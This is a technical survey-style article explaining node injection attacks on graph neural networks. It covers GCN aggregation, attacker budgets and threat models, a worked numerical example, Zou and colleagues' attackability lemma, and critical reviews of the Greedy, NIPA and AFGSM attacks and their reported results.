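# Node injection attacks on graph neural networks

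## How an added node can change the label of an existing one

In a node injection attack, an attacker adds new nodes to a network to try to make a machine-learning model mislabel existing ones. The attacker might register fake accounts on a social platform and connect them to real users, or publish fake papers that cite real ones. The existing nodes and the links between them stay the same. The attack can still change an existing node's label because the model is a graph neural network (GNN), which classifies each node partly from its own description and partly from the nodes linked to it.

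### Averaging over neighbours

A graph consists of nodes and edges, which link pairs of nodes. Here each node also has a list of numbers, called its features. Cora, a citation graph often used in this literature's experiments, has 2,708 papers as nodes, 5,429 citation links as edges, and 1,433 features per paper that record the words it contains. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes. Node classification means predicting the classes of most nodes from the known classes of a few. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), on only 20 labelled papers per class. The GCN has since become the standard simple GNN.

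A classifier that used only each paper's words would be less accurate than one that also used the links between papers. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports accuracies of 56% for a two-layer network that ignores the links and 80% for a two-layer GCN. Links help because papers tend to cite others on the same topic (homophily), so averaging a paper's features with those of its neighbours reduces the effect of chance word choices in that paper.

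The GCN computes a new list of numbers for each node, its representation, in layers. For node $v$ the rule is

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}\; h_u^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big).$$

$N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. The rule also links every node to itself so that its own features enter the sum, and $\tilde d$ is a node's degree (its number of links), including that self-link. $W$ is a matrix of weights that the model learns from the labelled nodes, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer starts from the raw features, and the model converts the last layer's output into class probabilities. With two layers, each node's prediction depends on its neighbours and their neighbours.

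The weight on a link depends on the degrees of the nodes at both ends. Suppose an attacker attaches a new node to a target that has two other neighbours. If the new node has no other links, its weight in the target's sum is $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 4}$, or about 0.35. If it also links to 99 other nodes, the weight falls to about 0.05. Some other GNNs take a plain average over neighbours, so the new node's weight would not depend on how many other links it has.

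Kipf and Welling treated citations as undirected links, which simplifies the mathematics and also makes injection possible. When a new paper cites an old one, it becomes the old paper's neighbour, so the network includes the new paper's features in the old paper's average.

### What the attacker may add

Write $A$ for the adjacency matrix of the original graph, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the nodes' features. After the injection the model receives larger matrices:

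$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ B^{T} & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_I \end{bmatrix}.$$

The blocks $A$ and $X$ are exactly the originals. The attacker chooses the rest: $B$ holds the links between original and injected nodes, $C$ the links among injected nodes, and $X_I$ the injected nodes' features. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, already used this block form, with one overall cap on the number of non-zero entries that the attacker could write. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, split the cap into separate limits. Their attacker solves

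$$\min_{B,\,C,\,X_I}\ \big|\{\, i \in T : M(G')_i = y_i \,\}\big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad N_I \le b,\quad \deg(v) \le d \ \text{ for each injected } v,\quad \|X_I\| \le \Delta_F.$$

$M$ is the target model, $G'$ the enlarged graph, $T$ the set of target nodes and $y_i$ the true label of node $i$. The attacker wants the model to make as few correct predictions on the target nodes as possible, but can inject at most $b$ nodes, each with at most $d$ links and with features within a fixed range. These limits are meant to keep the injection hard to notice.

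Papers differ widely in how much they let an attacker add. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, Zou and colleagues allow 500 injected nodes with up to 100 links each, and keep the injected features between −1 and 1, while real features range from −1.39 to 1.64. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) allows one injected node, with one link, for each target. It also caps how many of the new node's features may be non-zero, which suits word-count data better than a numerical range does.

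Injected nodes change the weights that the GCN derives from the block $A$, even though $A$ itself stays fixed. Each new link to the target raises its degree, which lowers the weight of every neighbour it already had. Even an injected node whose features are all zero would slightly reduce the influence of the original neighbours.

A modification attack, the older kind, instead adds or deletes links between existing nodes and alters their features, with a budget that limits the number of changes. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares injection with a version of modification in which each existing feature may change only by a small amount $\epsilon$. An injected node's features, by contrast, may take any value between the smallest and largest entries in the whole feature matrix. An injection attacker therefore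 cannot edit existing links or features, but can choose all the features of the new node within that range. Researchers usually justify this tradeoff as more realistic because, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions, a real adversary may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges.

### Timing, knowledge and aim

An evasion attack happens after training, so it leaves the learned weights $W$ unchanged and alters only the graph that the model receives at prediction time. In a poisoning attack, the attacker injects nodes before the model trains or retrains, so the nodes also influence the weights. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to work out what the model would learn from each altered graph before judging which alteration is best. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) therefore formulates it as one optimisation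 nested in another.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access, including to the model's parameters, and can calculate which small change to an injected feature would do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the model's design and parameters, but the term is otherwise used loosely, as *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) points out. The black-box attacker of Jin and colleagues has no training labels but may query the model for its outputs. Zou and colleagues apply the term to an attacker who has the full graph and the training labels but no access to the model, whom Jin and colleagues would class as gray-box. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) gives its attacker the true labels of only a small subset of the test nodes. *PEANUT* (2026) assumes access to node embeddings, internal representations that a deployed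 service might well not expose. Two success rates reported for black-box attacks may therefore involve attackers with very different access.

An attacker who cannot access the target model can train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, on whatever data is available. The attacker designs the injected nodes against the surrogate, on which they can run any calculation, and then adds the nodes to the real graph, hoping they have the same effect there. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trains a generator of features and links against a surrogate GNN, then uses it to produce one malicious node per attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), which introduced an influential modification attack called Nettack, reports that changes computed on a surrogate also misled all three of the other models tested. Lan and Yuan, however, argue that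 a surrogate's boundaries between classes can differ from the target's, and they query the target directly instead.

A targeted attack aims to change the label of one node or a small chosen set, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Some papers, including that of Wang and colleagues, instead use "targeted" for attacks that force a particular wrong label. Lan and Yuan also use the word this way, and call their attack "untargeted" because any wrong label counts as success, even though it concentrates on one node at a time.

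### A worked example

Suppose a single-layer GNN computes a plain average of a node's features and those of its neighbours. Each node has two features, and the model assigns class 1 when the first number of the average is larger and class 2 when the second is. The model has no learned weights, so the arithmetic is easy to follow.

The target node has features (1, 0), and its two neighbours have features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4). The three vectors sum to (2.6, 0.4), and dividing by three gives (0.87, 0.13), so the model assigns class 1 by a wide margin.

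Now the attacker injects one node with features (−2, 2) and links it to the target. The sum becomes (0.6, 2.4). Dividing by four gives (0.15, 0.60), and the model assigns class 2, even though the target and its two original neighbours have the same features as before.

If the injected node has features (0, 1) instead, it looks like an ordinary member of class 2, but the attack fails because the average is (0.65, 0.35), which is still class 1. The attacker would need three such nodes to change the label.

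| Original neighbours | Injected nodes | New average | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | (0.87, 0.13) | 1 |
| 2 | one at (−2, 2) | (0.15, 0.60) | 2 |
| 2 | one at (0, 1) | (0.65, 0.35) | 1 |
| 2 | three at (0, 1) | (0.43, 0.57) | 2 |
| 20 | three at (−2, 2) | (0.51, 0.37) | 1 |
| 20 | four at (−2, 2) | (0.41, 0.43) | 2 |

In the last two rows, the target has 20 neighbours with the same starting average of (0.87, 0.13). To change its label, the attacker now needs four extreme nodes instead of one, or sixteen ordinary ones.

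A single inequality covers every row. Let $n$ be the number of vectors in the original average (the target plus its neighbours), $m$ the lead of class 1 in that average, and $g$ the lead of class 2 in an injected node's own features. Then $k$ injected nodes change the label when

$$k\,g > n\,m.$$

In the small neighbourhood, $n\,m = 3 \times 0.733 = 2.2$. The node at (−2, 2) has $g = 4$, which is enough on its own to exceed this, but the node at (0, 1) has $g = 1$, which is not.

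The attacker chooses the factor $g$, and injection is powerful because the attacker controls the new node's features. If features had no limit, $g$ could be as large as the attacker wanted, and one injected node would always be enough to change the label. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted values that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) calculates it for the GCN's weighted mean. With $n$ genuine values, the breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible, because a single bad value is enough, compared with one half for the median.

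The breakdown point assumes an attacker who can give nodes any feature values, but real attack budgets limit those values. If injected features in the example had to stay within the existing range of 0 to 1, the node at (−2, 2) would not be allowed and the attacker's best option would be (0, 1). In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) concede that real perturbations of a graph are bounded, but expect a strong attacker to pick neighbours with very different features. For one node they plotted under a modification attack, about a quarter of the neighbours were adversarial, and these pushed the output outside the region spanned by the genuine neighbours.

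An experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues suggests that a range limit gives a real graph little protection, because one well-chosen neighbour with genuine features was usually enough to change a node's predicted class. They trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and on Citeseer, another citation graph, and then tried every possible single-link change at every node. Adding one link to another existing node could change the predicted class of 79.57% of nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer. The experiment favours the attacker, both because every link could be tried against the actual model and because an existing node brings in its own neighbours' influence through the second layer, which a newly made node would not.

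The same experiment suggests that an injection attacker loses little by being unable to delete links. Deleting one link changed the label of only about 14% of nodes in either graph, and an attacker who could either add or delete a link succeeded on exactly as many nodes as one who could only add.

The factor $n$ is a property of the target node. When a node has few links, each new term makes up a large share of its sum, so low-degree nodes are the easiest to attack. Cora has about four links per node on average, which puts most of its papers much closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. Geisler and colleagues single out low-degree nodes as especially hard to defend, and the Nettack paper found high-degree nodes harder to attack, though only slightly. A high degree does not guarantee protection, since Chen, Li and colleagues found a paper in Cora with 12 links and a neighbourhood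 entirely of its own class whose label still changed after one link was added.

Real GNNs differ from the example in ways that mostly help the attacker. Learned weights determine which features count towards which class, so an attacker who knows or can estimate them can use the feature budget where it has the most effect. A second layer lets an injected node affect a target through a shared neighbour, without a direct link. *PEANUT* reports that, across a range of architectures, damage grows with the budget in most cases and is greater in models that rely more heavily on local averaging.

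### Which models injection can affect

The example used one very simple model. Zou and colleagues used three definitions and a short lemma to show which models injection can affect at all.

- A model is *permutation invariant* if renumbering the nodes leaves every node's prediction the same. Models that sum or average over neighbours have this property, because the order of the terms does not matter.
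- A model is *structural-ignorant* if it gives the same predictions on any two graphs with the same features, whatever their links. The classifier that reads only each paper's words is of this kind.
- A model is *GIA-attackable* (GIA stands for graph injection attack) if there exist two graphs $G_1$ and $G_2$ that share a node $i$, such that $G_1$ is an induced subgraph of $G_2$ and the model labels $i$ differently in each. An induced subgraph is what remains after the removal of some nodes together with their links, so $G_2$ is simply $G_1$ with extra nodes added and every original link intact.

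The lemma states that any permutation-invariant model that is not structural-ignorant is GIA-attackable. Most GNNs meet both conditions.

The proof joins two graphs at a shared node. If a model depends on structure, there are two graphs with the same $N$ nodes and the same features, but different links, in which some node $i$ receives different labels, say red in the first and blue in the second. A third graph contains $i$ once and two copies of the other $N-1$ nodes. One copy is wired to $i$ and internally as in the first graph, and the other as in the second. Injecting $N-1$ nodes into either original graph can produce this third graph, and permutation invariance ensures that the order in which the nodes are listed makes no difference. Because the model can't label $i$ both red and blue in the third graph, the injection must change the label of $i$ in at least one of the original graphs.

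The lemma is a weak existence result. It shows that one of the two graphs has a vulnerable node, but it does not identify the graph or the node. The graph a company runs its model on may therefore be the safe one, and the vulnerable node may not be one an attacker cares about. The injected features are not a problem, since they copy features already in the graph, but the attack requires too many nodes. On a graph the size of Cora, the construction adds 2,707 fake papers to attack one real paper, far more than any budget in the literature allows. The lemma also does not provide a way to find a smaller attack or indicate whether one exists.

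The lemma also doesn't distinguish fragile models from robust ones. If the average in the worked example is replaced with a feature-by-feature median, as Chen, Li and colleagues propose for defence, the model is still permutation invariant and still depends on links, so the lemma still applies. But one injected node at (−2, 2) now moves the target's representation only from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), and a second moves it to (0.6, 0.4), which is still class 1. The label changes with the third, when there are as many injected nodes as the target and its original neighbours combined.

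## 2018 to early 2020: the first fake-node attacks

The lemma still leaves the attacker to find a small combination of links and word entries that changes the target's label. With 68 new nodes in Cora, there are some 186,000 possible links and 97,000 possible word entries to choose from. Researchers published three methods for this search between 2018 and early 2020. Greedy follows the target model's gradients, NIPA learns by trial and error, and AFGSM simplifies the model enough that a formula gives the best links and features.

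### Greedy and Greedy-GAN

Attacks on image classifiers usually shift every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, which the gradient supplies. A link can't shift slightly, because it either exists or does not, and the word features in Cora and Citeseer are also 0 or 1. Wang, Cheng and colleagues therefore used the gradient only to rank possible changes. They measured the damage to a set $S$ of target nodes as

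$$J = \sum_{i \in S} \Big( \max_{j} f_{i,j} - f_{i,y_i} \Big),$$

where $f_{i,j}$ is the model's score for class $j$ at node $i$, before conversion into probabilities, and $y_i$ is the correct class. The attack then runs as follows.

1. Start with injected nodes that have no features and no links.
2. Calculate the gradient of $J$ with respect to every link an injected node could have, and add the missing link with the largest value.
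3. Do the same for the injected nodes' features, and set the one with the largest value to 1.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

As printed, the formula gives no gradient for a target the model still labels correctly, because its two terms are then the same score. A working version presumably takes the maximum over only the wrong classes, as AFGSM does.

Nothing in Greedy keeps an injected node's features realistic. Greedy-GAN adds a discriminator $D$, a small neural network that reads one node's features and guesses whether the node is real or injected. The name refers to generative adversarial networks, which train a generator and a discriminator against each other. The attacker now solves

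$$\max_{B,\,C,\,X_I}\ \min_{D}\ \ J + c\,L\big(D(X'), Y\big),$$

where $Y$ records which nodes are real and $L$ is the discriminator's error. The discriminator tries to lower $L$ and the attacker tries to raise it. The weight $c$ sets how much the attacker values realism relative to damage. The program alternates between 100 greedy changes to the graph and 10 updates of the discriminator, and it can also remove links and features it added earlier.

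In the main test, the attacker chose 100 random target nodes and injected new nodes equal to 2.5% of the graph, with about 10 links each. The researchers attacked two versions of the GCN, one with "symmetric" normalisation, which uses the degree-based weights given earlier, and one with "row-wise" normalisation, which takes a plain average. The last two rows of the table give the F1 score of a separate fake-node detector, which combines the share of fakes it catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A lower F1 means the fakes are harder to spot.

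| | Cora, row-wise | Cora, symmetric | Citeseer, row-wise | Citeseer, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Random injection | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GradArgmax | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Greedy-GAN | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Detector F1, Greedy | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Detector F1, Greedy-GAN | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

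The researchers adapted GradArgmax, an older attack on links, to injected nodes with random features. Choosing only the links lowered accuracy on row-wise Cora from 0.84 to 0.53, and choosing the features as well lowered it to 0.08. The budget was large, with roughly 680 new links for 100 targets in a graph where a paper averages about four links. But random injection with the same budget lowered accuracy by only seven percentage points, so most of the damage came from the choice of links and features.

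Even random links do serious harm if the attacker can add enough of them. In another experiment, the attacker targeted Cora's whole test set by injecting 5% new nodes with 10,000 links, almost twice as many links as Cora has. Random injection lowered row-wise accuracy to 0.34, and Greedy lowered it to 0.11.

The number of links mattered about as much as the number of nodes. On Citeseer, with 10 links per injected node, accuracy fell from 0.14 to 0.01 as the share of injected nodes rose from 1% to 3%. With 25 links per node, injecting just 1% lowered accuracy to 0.06.

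Greedy-GAN sometimes did more damage than Greedy, even though it has an extra constraint. Wang, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to Greedy getting stuck in poor solutions that the discriminator's term helps to smooth out.

The detector results are weaker evidence than the accuracy results. The researchers trained the detector on randomly generated fakes but tested it on fakes produced by the attacks. It also used each node's features without comparing them with those of its neighbours. Their check on the graph's structure was even looser. They counted the graph's connected components (its separate pieces) and found that attacks on single nodes changed the count by less than 3%, but a fake node with 50 links inside the largest component would not change the count at all.

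Making the fake nodes more realistic appeared to weaken the attack only slightly. On row-wise Cora, accuracy stayed between 0.04 and 0.08 for every $c$ from 0.001 to 10, and rose to 0.33 only at $c = 1000$. The researchers plotted accuracy for these settings but not the detector's F1, so it is unclear how much more realistic the higher values made the fake nodes.

In attacks on a single node, three injected nodes with about five links each reduced accuracy on the targets to between 0.08 and 0.11. Forcing a particular wrong class was harder, with success ranging from 73% to 90% depending on the class. The "90% on average" in the paper's abstract therefore describes only the easiest classes. In attacks on groups of nodes, classes with few members were the hardest to force.

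These attacks took place at prediction time, but retraining did not restore accuracy. After 50 more rounds of training on the altered row-wise Cora graph, accuracy on the 100 targets was 0.06 under Greedy and 0.01 under Greedy-GAN.

### Accuracy by node degree

Wang, Cheng and colleagues were also the first to measure how an injection attack affects nodes of different degrees. They report one run on row-wise Citeseer.

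| Target's degree | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | Over 20 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Greedy | 0.037 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Greedy, after retraining | 0.025 | 0.417 | 0.667 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Greedy-GAN | 0.037 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

The trend matches the inequality $k\,g > n\,m$ from the worked example, but the evidence is thin at the top of the range. The fractions in every row fit a split of 81, 12, 6 and 1 targets, so the perfect score above degree 20 appears to rest on a single target. The low-degree result is much firmer, since only about 3 of 81 such targets kept their correct label under Greedy.

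The largest graph in these experiments came from the discussion site Reddit, with 232,965 posts as nodes and 11.6 million links. The attacked model was GraphSAGE, a GNN that handles large graphs by averaging over a random sample of each node's neighbours. Sampling gives some protection, since an adversarial link may not be in the sample. Changing existing links lowered accuracy on single targets from 0.98 to 0.95, while injecting nodes lowered it to 0.07.

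The researchers attribute the gap to Reddit's continuous features, which let an injected node introduce values that a 0/1 feature could not. They report no cap on the size of those values, and a budget that counts non-zero entries does not limit how large each entry can be. The 0.07 may therefore reflect a missing limit more than a weakness of GraphSAGE.

### NIPA: poisoning as a sequence of decisions

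Greedy designs its nodes to attack a model that has already been trained. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced NIPA (node injection poisoning attack), which instead aims to corrupt the training itself and lower accuracy across the whole graph. The work was presented at the Web Conference in April 2020 as *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Node Injections*.

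Poisoning gives the attacker another choice, because an injected node can carry a label into the training set. A fake paper that links to physics papers but has the label "biology" teaches the model a false association. NIPA assumes that the attacker can choose these labels freely and that the model's owner will train on them. The attacker looks for the injected links $E_I$ and labels $T_I$ that cause the most errors on the unlabelled nodes $U$:

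$$\max_{E_I,\,T_I}\ \sum_{i \in U} \mathbb{1}\big[M_{\theta}(G')_i \neq y_i\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{training loss on } G', \qquad |E_I| \le \Delta.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ counts one for each error, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

NIPA builds the attack one link at a time using reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns from rewards which actions to take.

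- The *state* is the poisoned graph so far, together with the current labels of the injected nodes. NIPA compresses the graph to a single list of numbers by averaging learned representations of all its nodes.
- An *action* has three parts. The agent picks an injected node, picks any other node to link it to, and then sets the injected node's label.
- The *reward* is +1 if the action increases the errors of a GCN that the attacker trains as a stand-in, and −1 otherwise.
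- The *episode* ends when the agent has added $\Delta$ links.

Splitting the action into three parts reduces the number of options to score. Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 papers, has seven classes, so with 28 injected nodes there are about 556,000 combinations of injected node, partner and label. Choosing the parts one at a time leaves fewer than 2,900 options to score. Three neural networks, one for each part, score the options using Q-learning, in which each network learns to estimate the total future reward that a choice will lead to.

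The reward is only +1 or −1 because adding one link barely changes accuracy, and Sun and colleagues found that using the raw change as the reward made learning unstable. The drawback is that a link that causes one new error gets the same reward as one that causes fifty. The attacker does not know the true labels of the nodes under attack, so the 2019 version measured errors on a separate validation set, and the published version measured them on the training nodes.

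Sun and colleagues set the number of links so that injected nodes had the same average degree as real ones. They compared NIPA with random linking and with FGA, a gradient-based method they adapted for injection. They also ran a version of NIPA that gave the injected nodes random labels.

| GCN accuracy | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.773 | 0.854 | 0.856 |
| NIPA, 1% injected nodes | 0.701 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
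| Random links, 10% | 0.715 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| FGA, 10% | 0.669 | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| NIPA with random labels, 10% | 0.630 | 0.721 | 0.704 |
| NIPA, 10% | 0.620 | 0.698 | 0.690 |

These drops are much smaller than Greedy's, but NIPA attacked every unlabelled node with far fewer links per target. At the 10% setting, it added about 1,600 links to Cora-ML, while Greedy used 10,000 against the whole test set of Cora.

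The evidence for choosing labels carefully is weaker than the NIPA paper suggests. NIPA beat the random-label version in all twelve reported comparisons, but always by less than the larger of the two methods' standard deviations over five runs. Its consistent advantage suggests a real but small effect of roughly one or two percentage points.

NIPA gives each injected node the average feature vector of the real nodes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, rather than designing its features. The NIPA paper describes the result as similar to real features. That is doubtful when the nodes are papers described by the words they contain, because each real entry is 0 or 1 and most are 0. Noise of that size would make practically every entry non-zero and nearly half of them negative. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* attributes NIPA's poor performance in attacks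 after training to the lack of designed features.

In another version of the paper, *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues argue that the attack would escape detection because the poisoned graph's overall statistics stay close to the original's. On Cora-ML, the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally links are spread over nodes, rose from 0.397 to 0.404 with 1% injected nodes and to 0.463 with 10%. They did not run a detector, and a few dozen strange nodes would hardly change the statistics of a whole graph. They also deleted up to 90% of the original links at random before attacking and found that NIPA did more damage as the graph became sparser, which agrees with the measurements by degree.

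The largest graph in these tests was Pubmed, with 19,717 nodes. At the 10% setting, the agent has to place almost 8,900 links there in every practice episode, and the reward at each step depends on a GCN fitted to the current graph. Even with the three-part action, the agent has to score every node as a possible partner each time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* that reinforcement learning required too much computation for large graphs. Chen, Yang and colleagues later left NIPA out of their comparison of injection attacks, partly because its code had not been released.

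### AFGSM: links and features from a formula

Wang, Luo and colleagues avoided the search by simplifying the model. Their method, the approximate fast gradient sign method (AFGSM), attacks one target node and expects the owner to retrain the model on the altered graph. It designs injected nodes against a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function:

$$Z = \hat A^2 X W.$$

$\hat A$ is the matrix of the GCN's link weights, and $W$ combines the learned weights of both layers. Each row of $Z$ holds one node's class scores.

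The attacker adds one node $a$ and decides in advance how many links it will have. Let $e_i$ be 1 if $a$ links to node $i$ and 0 otherwise, so that the weight on that link is $b_i = e_i/\sqrt{\tilde d_a \tilde d_i}$. AFGSM then assumes that the degrees of the existing nodes do not change. Under that approximation, the new weight matrix is the old one with an extra row and column, and squaring it gives the new scores of the target $t$:

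$$Z'_t \approx \big[\hat A^2 X W\big]_t \;+\; b_t \sum_i b_i\, x_i W \;+\; \Big(\sum_i b_i \hat A_{it} + \frac{b_t}{\tilde d_a}\Big)\, x_a W.$$

The first term is the target's original score. The second is the influence of existing nodes that $a$ has brought within two steps of the target. The third is the influence of $a$'s own features $x_a$, which reach the target directly or through a shared neighbour.

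**Features.** The attacker wants to reduce the lead of the true class $y$ over a rival class $c$. Let $w_j = W_{jy} - W_{jc}$ measure how much more feature $j$ counts towards the true class than towards the rival. The features $x_a$ appear only in the third term, multiplied by a positive number, so the best choice is to set feature $j$ to 1 whenever $w_j$ is negative, whatever links the node has. In a citation graph, the fake paper should contain the words that the model associates more with the rival class.

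**Links.** Once the attacker has decided whether $a$ links to the target, the expression is linear in the remaining links. Each existing node $i$ gets a score, up to a common positive factor:

$$s_i = e_t\,\frac{x_i \cdot w}{\sqrt{\tilde d_a \tilde d_i}} \;+\; A_{it}\,\frac{x_a \cdot w}{\tilde d_i}.$$

The attacker links $a$ to the nodes with the lowest scores. The first part of the score favours low-degree nodes whose own features point to the rival class. The second part applies only to the target's existing neighbours ($A_{it} = 1$) and favours those with few links, because they pass on more of what they receive from $a$.

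In a *direct* attack, $e_t = 1$ and both parts contribute. In an *indirect* attack, the injected node is not allowed to link to the target, so $e_t = 0$ and only links to the target's neighbours have an effect.

Wang, Luo and colleagues justify the approximation on the grounds that one new node hardly changes a large graph. But the error depends on the degrees of the nodes involved. If a target has two neighbours, one direct link to the new node raises $\tilde d_t$ from 3 to 4, however large the rest of the graph is. The approximation is therefore least accurate for the low-degree nodes that are easiest to attack. AFGSM recalculates all degrees before it adds the next node, which stops the errors from building up.

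Two further constraints make the injected nodes less conspicuous. An injected node can't combine two features that never occur together in an original node, so a fake paper can't contain two words that no real paper has together. It must also have as many features as the average real node. AFGSM meets these constraints by drawing a random sample from the helpful features. Random sampling loses some of the formula's advantage, because with a fixed number of features the attacker would do better to choose those with the most negative $w_j$.

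Lan and Yuan argue more generally that choosing a node's features before its links may coordinate the two poorly. This order does not harm the ideal features in AFGSM's linear model, because they do not depend on the links, but they would in a model with non-linear layers. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* also criticises AFGSM as hard to apply to GNNs other than the GCN.

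### Injecting nodes all at once or one at a time

For comparison, Wang, Luo and colleagues adapted three older attacks to injection: Nettack, a plain gradient attack called FGSM, and Meta-attack, which calculates how each change would affect the model after retraining. The older methods edit an existing graph, so the attacker must also choose how to add the new nodes. In *one-time injection*, the attacker adds all the nodes at the start, with some initial links to the target, and then optimises their links and features together. In *sequential injection*, which AFGSM uses, the attacker adds one node and optimises it before adding the next.

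Every attack could use 10 nodes and 20 links against a single target. The researchers tested 50 targets that the surrogate had classified correctly: the 10 it was most confident about, the 10 it was least confident about and 30 chosen at random. They retrained the model five times for each target. The table gives the retrained GCN's accuracy on these targets.

| Attack | Citeseer, one-time | Citeseer, sequential | Cora, one-time | Cora, sequential |
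|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 0.248 | 0.252 | 0.324 | 0.316 |
| FGSM | 0.216 | 0.156 | 0.292 | 0.256 |
| Meta-attack | 0.104 | 0.120 | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Sequential injection helped FGSM and hurt Meta-attack. The paper's hypothesis is that a simple gradient is a poor guide when there are many possible links to choose from at once, so fixing each node's number of links prevents bad choices, whereas Meta-attack has better information about each change and can use the extra freedom.

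They also report that one-time attacks worked best when every injected node started with a link to the target. This was true for Nettack, whose accuracy figure on Citeseer fell to 0.248, from 0.480 with no initial links. But FGSM against the GCN did slightly better on both graphs when only half the nodes started with a link.

### What AFGSM gained and cost

For the main comparison, the researchers ran each older attack with its better injection strategy. They also tested a version of AFGSM that retrains the surrogate after each new node. The table again gives GCN accuracy on the targets.

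| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | DBLP | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.892 | 0.928 | 0.880 | 0.904 |
| Random injection | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.712 | 0.848 |
| Nettack | 0.248 | 0.324 | 0.268 | 0.152 |
| FGSM | 0.156 | 0.256 | 0.260 | 0.120 |
| Meta-attack | 0.104 | 0.188 | too slow | too slow |
| AFGSM | 0.224 | 0.304 | 0.252 | 0.156 |
| AFGSM, retrained surrogate | 0.104 | 0.212 | 0.216 | 0.136 |

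AFGSM was therefore no stronger than the best older methods on small graphs, but it was faster. With $n$ existing nodes, $n_I$ injected nodes, $f$ features per injected node and $d$ possible features, its running time grows as $n_I(n + fd)$. FGSM's running time grows with $n^2$ for every link it adds. In timed runs on parts of DBLP, a citation graph, Meta-attack took up to 3,000 times as long as AFGSM and could not handle more than 13,000 nodes. FGSM stopped working at about 30,000 nodes on the same machine.

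Only AFGSM could attack a sample of 149,177 Reddit posts. The researchers let it choose links but not features, and scaled the budget to the target, so a post with 40 links was attacked with 20 injected nodes that had 40 links in total. GCN accuracy fell from 0.860 to 0.572, while random injection had no effect. This attack was far weaker than Greedy's, which scored 0.07 on Reddit, but the models, budgets and timing all differ.

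A test on the smaller graphs suggests that the features explain part of the gap. AFGSM did much less damage when it had to use random features from real nodes and could choose only the links. Features were relatively unimportant in the Nettack experiments, but Nettack could make only slight changes to the features of existing nodes.

Indirect attacks still changed some labels, but far fewer than direct ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues included them because some users accept friend requests only from people with whom they share a friend. Later in 2020, Dai, Zhu and Luo showed in *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* that fake nodes two steps from a target could be much more effective. Their attacker controls three existing nodes of one class and attaches to each two fake nodes whose features are designed to strengthen that class. The model then tends to assign that class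 to any node that gains links to all three controlled nodes, with an average success rate of 83%. The attack isn't a pure injection, since it needs new links between existing nodes.

### Graph sizes and undefended models

Apart from the two Reddit tests, every graph in these experiments had fewer than 20,000 nodes, and most had fewer than 3,000. The attack budgets were also large relative to the targets. If a Cora paper has four neighbours, ten injected nodes can outnumber the paper and its neighbours two to one, which is enough to defeat even the median from the worked example.

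Most of the attacked models were standard ones with no defence. AFGSM's results on other models suggest that how a model weights neighbours affects its vulnerability. On DBLP, the attack cut the GCN's accuracy to 0.252 but left the graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, at 0.528. DeepWalk, which represents nodes using random walks along the links and ignores features, kept 0.604. AFGSM designs its nodes for a GCN, so the other models may have stayed more accurate partly because the attack transferred poorly to them.

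None of the three groups tested a model built to resist attack or one whose owner removed suspicious nodes before training. Wang, Cheng and colleagues listed defence as future work.

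## 2020: the KDD Cup attack-and-defence competition

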